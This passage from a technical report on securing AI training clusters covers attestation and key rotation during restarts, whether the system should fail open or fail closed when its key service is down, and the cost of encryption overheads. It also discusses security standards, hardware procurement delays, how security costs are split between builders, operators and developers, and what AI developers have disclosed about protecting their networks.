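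Spare servers can remove most of this delay. Meta keeps some powered on and ready, because getting a replacement from its internal cloud after a failure can take up to five minutes. The company could attest these spares in advance and repeat the check every few hours. When a server fails, the key service would only have to confirm that a spare's latest check is still valid before giving the spare the job's key. On rack-scale systems, the spare usually has to be in the same rack as the failed server, because the scale-up network does not extend beyond the rack.

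A restart is also a convenient time to change the job's key. In ordinary synchronous training, all the servers stop and rebuild their connections after a failure, so none is still using the old key. With nine restarts a day, a stolen key would usually stop working within a few hours. The company should still revoke a server's access immediately if it suspects an intrusion.

Larger jobs may not be able to stop everything so often. At about 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Their newer system divides the job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. If a server fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

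This system requires the key service to admit thousands of accelerators to a running job, because healthy replicas are still using the current key when the recovering one returns. The recovering GPUs also download the model's latest state from healthy ones over HTTP. An operator who copies this design should require both ends of each download to authenticate, because the downloads together contain the whole model.

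Planned maintenance needs similar care. Firmware and operating-system upgrades interrupted Llama 3's training at least once a day, and *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches among the reasons for such stops. New firmware changes the measurements in an attestation report, so the verifier will reject every updated server until it has the new reference values. The company should add these values first, update a few servers as a trial, and remove the old values once the upgrade is complete.

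### Failing open or failing closed

A failure of the key service does not immediately stop a running job, because the network cards already have their keys. But if a server fails during the outage, its replacement cannot get a key. A system that fails open admits the replacement without the usual checks so that training can resume, while one that fails closed makes the job wait until the key service recovers.

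If the system fails open, an intruder could overload the key service, crash a legitimate server and connect another machine in its place. Failing closed is safer, but anyone who can disable the key service can then keep the job from restarting.

The cost of failing closed depends mainly on how long outages last. If interruptions occur at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, an outage of *L* hours stops the job for an average of:

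*L* − (1 − e<sup>−*λL*</sup>) / *λ*

At one interruption every 2.6 hours, *λ* is about 0.38. A one-hour outage has a 32% chance of coinciding with a restart and delays the job by 10 minutes on average. A key service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If that downtime comes as nine one-hour outages, the job loses about 1.5 hours in total. In a single 24-hour outage, the job would lose more than 21 hours, because a server would almost certainly fail early on.

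The company should therefore fail closed for training traffic and focus on preventing long outages. It needs several copies of the key service, with separate power supplies and network connections, and a recovery procedure that staff have practised. The verifier may also depend on outside services, such as NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates. The company can keep a local copy of that list and decide in advance how old the copy may become.

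A compromise is to let spares that have recently passed attestation join even when the verifier is down. Each spare would hold a signed pass that lasts, say, 12 hours, and a simpler backup service would release the job's key to any spare with a valid pass. But an intruder who took over a spare after its last check could use the pass until it expired.

Other connections can follow different rules. A server that cannot authenticate to the logging system can store its logs locally and send them later. It can do the same with checkpoints if it has enough disk space. Management controllers should fail closed, except for emergency access. An engineer tests these rules by switching off the key service during a trial job and then disconnecting a server.

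### The price of a slowdown

If an accelerator-hour is worth $3, the cluster's time is worth $96,000 an hour. A 1% loss costs $960 an hour, or $8.4 million a year.

Three dollars per GPU-hour is now slightly low for recent hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a market price of $2.82 for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200. At the B200 price, a 1% loss costs $10.3 million a year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a much higher median posted on-demand price of $5.45 for the newest group of GPUs in November 2026. The same loss would cost $15.3 million at that price, but few customers would pay the posted price for 32,000 GPUs. Prices may also be falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at the end of November.

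The table applies the $3 and $3.68 prices to the delays in this section and the overheads from earlier sections. It converts longer training steps into lost output, so a step that takes 13% longer counts as an 11.7% loss.

| Cause of the loss | Output lost | Yearly cost at $3 | Yearly cost at $3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key service down for nine separate hours a year | 0.02% | $0.14 million | $0.18 million |
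| Encryption in network cards, as in the 5-second step | 0.5% | $4.2 million | $5.2 million |
| One extra minute per restart | 0.64% | $5.4 million | $6.6 million |
| Encryption in network cards, if accelerators wait for the network 40% of the time | 4.2% | $35 million | $43 million |
| Confidential computing, mixture of experts | 10% | $84 million | $103 million |
| Confidential computing, 16-bit model | 11.7% | $98 million | $121 million |
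| Confidential computing, 8-bit model | 19.4% | $164 million | $201 million |

Only the last three losses in the table are measurements. Asad and Grunseid made them inside a single server, so training across servers could lose much more. The encryption figures for network cards assume a 10% loss of throughput, so the company should replace them with its own measurements. The table also leaves out the cost of new equipment and of the staff to run it.

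The company owns its cluster and pays no rent, so these amounts are the value of the training it could have done or the computing time it could have sold. They are a reason to encrypt the scale-out network first. Confidential computing is hard to justify at these prices unless the company expects attackers with administrator rights or physical access to its servers.

### Standards and purchasing requirements

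In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of an AI training centre with widely used security standards, including NIST's general catalogue of security controls, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (a common type of independent audit). It found that the standards remain a useful foundation but were not designed for AI training. For example, they assume that operators can inspect internal traffic, and they do not sufficiently cover how to protect checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model.

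As a result, a cluster could pass a conventional audit while its training traffic remained unauthenticated. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where an accelerator network needs a substitute. It also recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the system and preparing response plans for events such as a poisoned checkpoint. The company in this example would need to document why a firewall cannot inspect RDMA traffic and which checks on the network cards replace that inspection.

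The SL5 draft takes a similar approach, adding requirements to NIST's catalogue. But Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, and most companies will not immediately need protection against the most capable states. IAPS recommends a standard that develops in phases, starting with current best practice. Governments could then require the standard in contracts and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers that they are secure.

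Purchasing requirements can take effect faster than a new standard. NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to use encryption and mutual authentication for "all east-west and north-south network traffic", which means traffic within the data centre and traffic entering or leaving it. Read literally, this covers gradients on the scale-out network. But NVIDIA gives mutual TLS "or equivalent" as the method, and TLS does not protect RDMA transfers. NVIDIA also does not specify whether RDMA or NVLink traffic counts, so a provider could encrypt only its ordinary services and claim to comply.

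NVIDIA also requires providers to name the technology that enforces their rules on traffic at the network's edge, and to state exactly where in a packet's path it does so. A customer could ask for the same information about the scale-out network to help resolve this ambiguity. The company in this example buys its own equipment, so NVIDIA's partner requirements do not apply to it, but it could put similar terms in its supplier contracts.

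### Hardware delays and divided costs

The SL5 draft is meant to let AI companies reach its standard within six months of deciding to. They can do this only if their accelerators already have the necessary features. A company that orders hardware without these features may be unable to meet the standard until its next generation of equipment.

Shortages make the wait longer. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, cited unnamed analysts who put the delivery time for 1,000 GPUs at 12 to 15 months in June. This is weak evidence, and the oversupply that The Information described in November may have shortened the delay. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so an operator upgrading its cluster then could not easily have rented a substitute. Taking all 32,000 accelerators offline for a week to replace network cards would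 cost about $20 million at $3.68 per accelerator per hour. Replacing the cards rack by rack, or during repairs, would cost less but leave the cluster with a mix of old and new cards for longer.

Because GPUs are scarce, operators of new AI data centres often choose processors with weaker isolation, according to a Lava Labs report described in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. The report also says that the high-speed networks in these data centres are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. The Foundation for American Innovation says that buyers have little bargaining power because so few companies make the specialised hardware.

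When one company owns everything, as in this example, it pays for the protection and also bears the loss if someone steals or damages its models. Often, though, one company builds the data centre, a cloud provider operates it and an AI developer rents it. The builder or provider then pays for better network cards, but the cards protect the developer's model. If the developer pays by the accelerator-hour, it pays for any slowdown that encryption causes. If the contract guarantees a certain training speed, the provider bears that cost instead and has a reason to leave encryption off.

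Each of the three may therefore wait for another to act. Their contract should state who chooses the cards, who runs the key service, who pays when a failed check stops a job and whether the developer may test the separation itself. The developer needs to settle these terms before the builder orders equipment because, as IAPS notes, security features are simpler and more cost-effective to include at the outset than to add later.

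IAPS argues that private firms spend too little on security from society's point of view because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, which may also affect national security and competitors. This is the main argument for government requirements or funding.

### What AI developers have disclosed

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's training network joins several nearby buildings into one RoCE network, where delays between buildings are about 30 times as long as those within a rack. Cables between buildings are generally easier to tap than cables inside a guarded room, so an operator with a similar network should encrypt those links early. The paper is about reliability, so it is poor evidence on whether Meta already encrypts them.

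Google has published the most about how its servers authenticate each other, while Anthropic and Microsoft have described narrower protections. None of these accounts establishes whether a training server has to prove its identity to the other servers in its job, or whether the gradients they exchange are encrypted.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief. Thiergart and colleagues state that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement of the whole document. The contributors' involvement shows that people responsible for security at both companies take these threats seriously, but it does not commit either company to the standard.

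Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a map of the network or a list of unprotected connections would help an attacker. They could still disclose what share of their internal traffic is authenticated, whether the scale-out network is included, and whether outside testers have tried to get past the checks.
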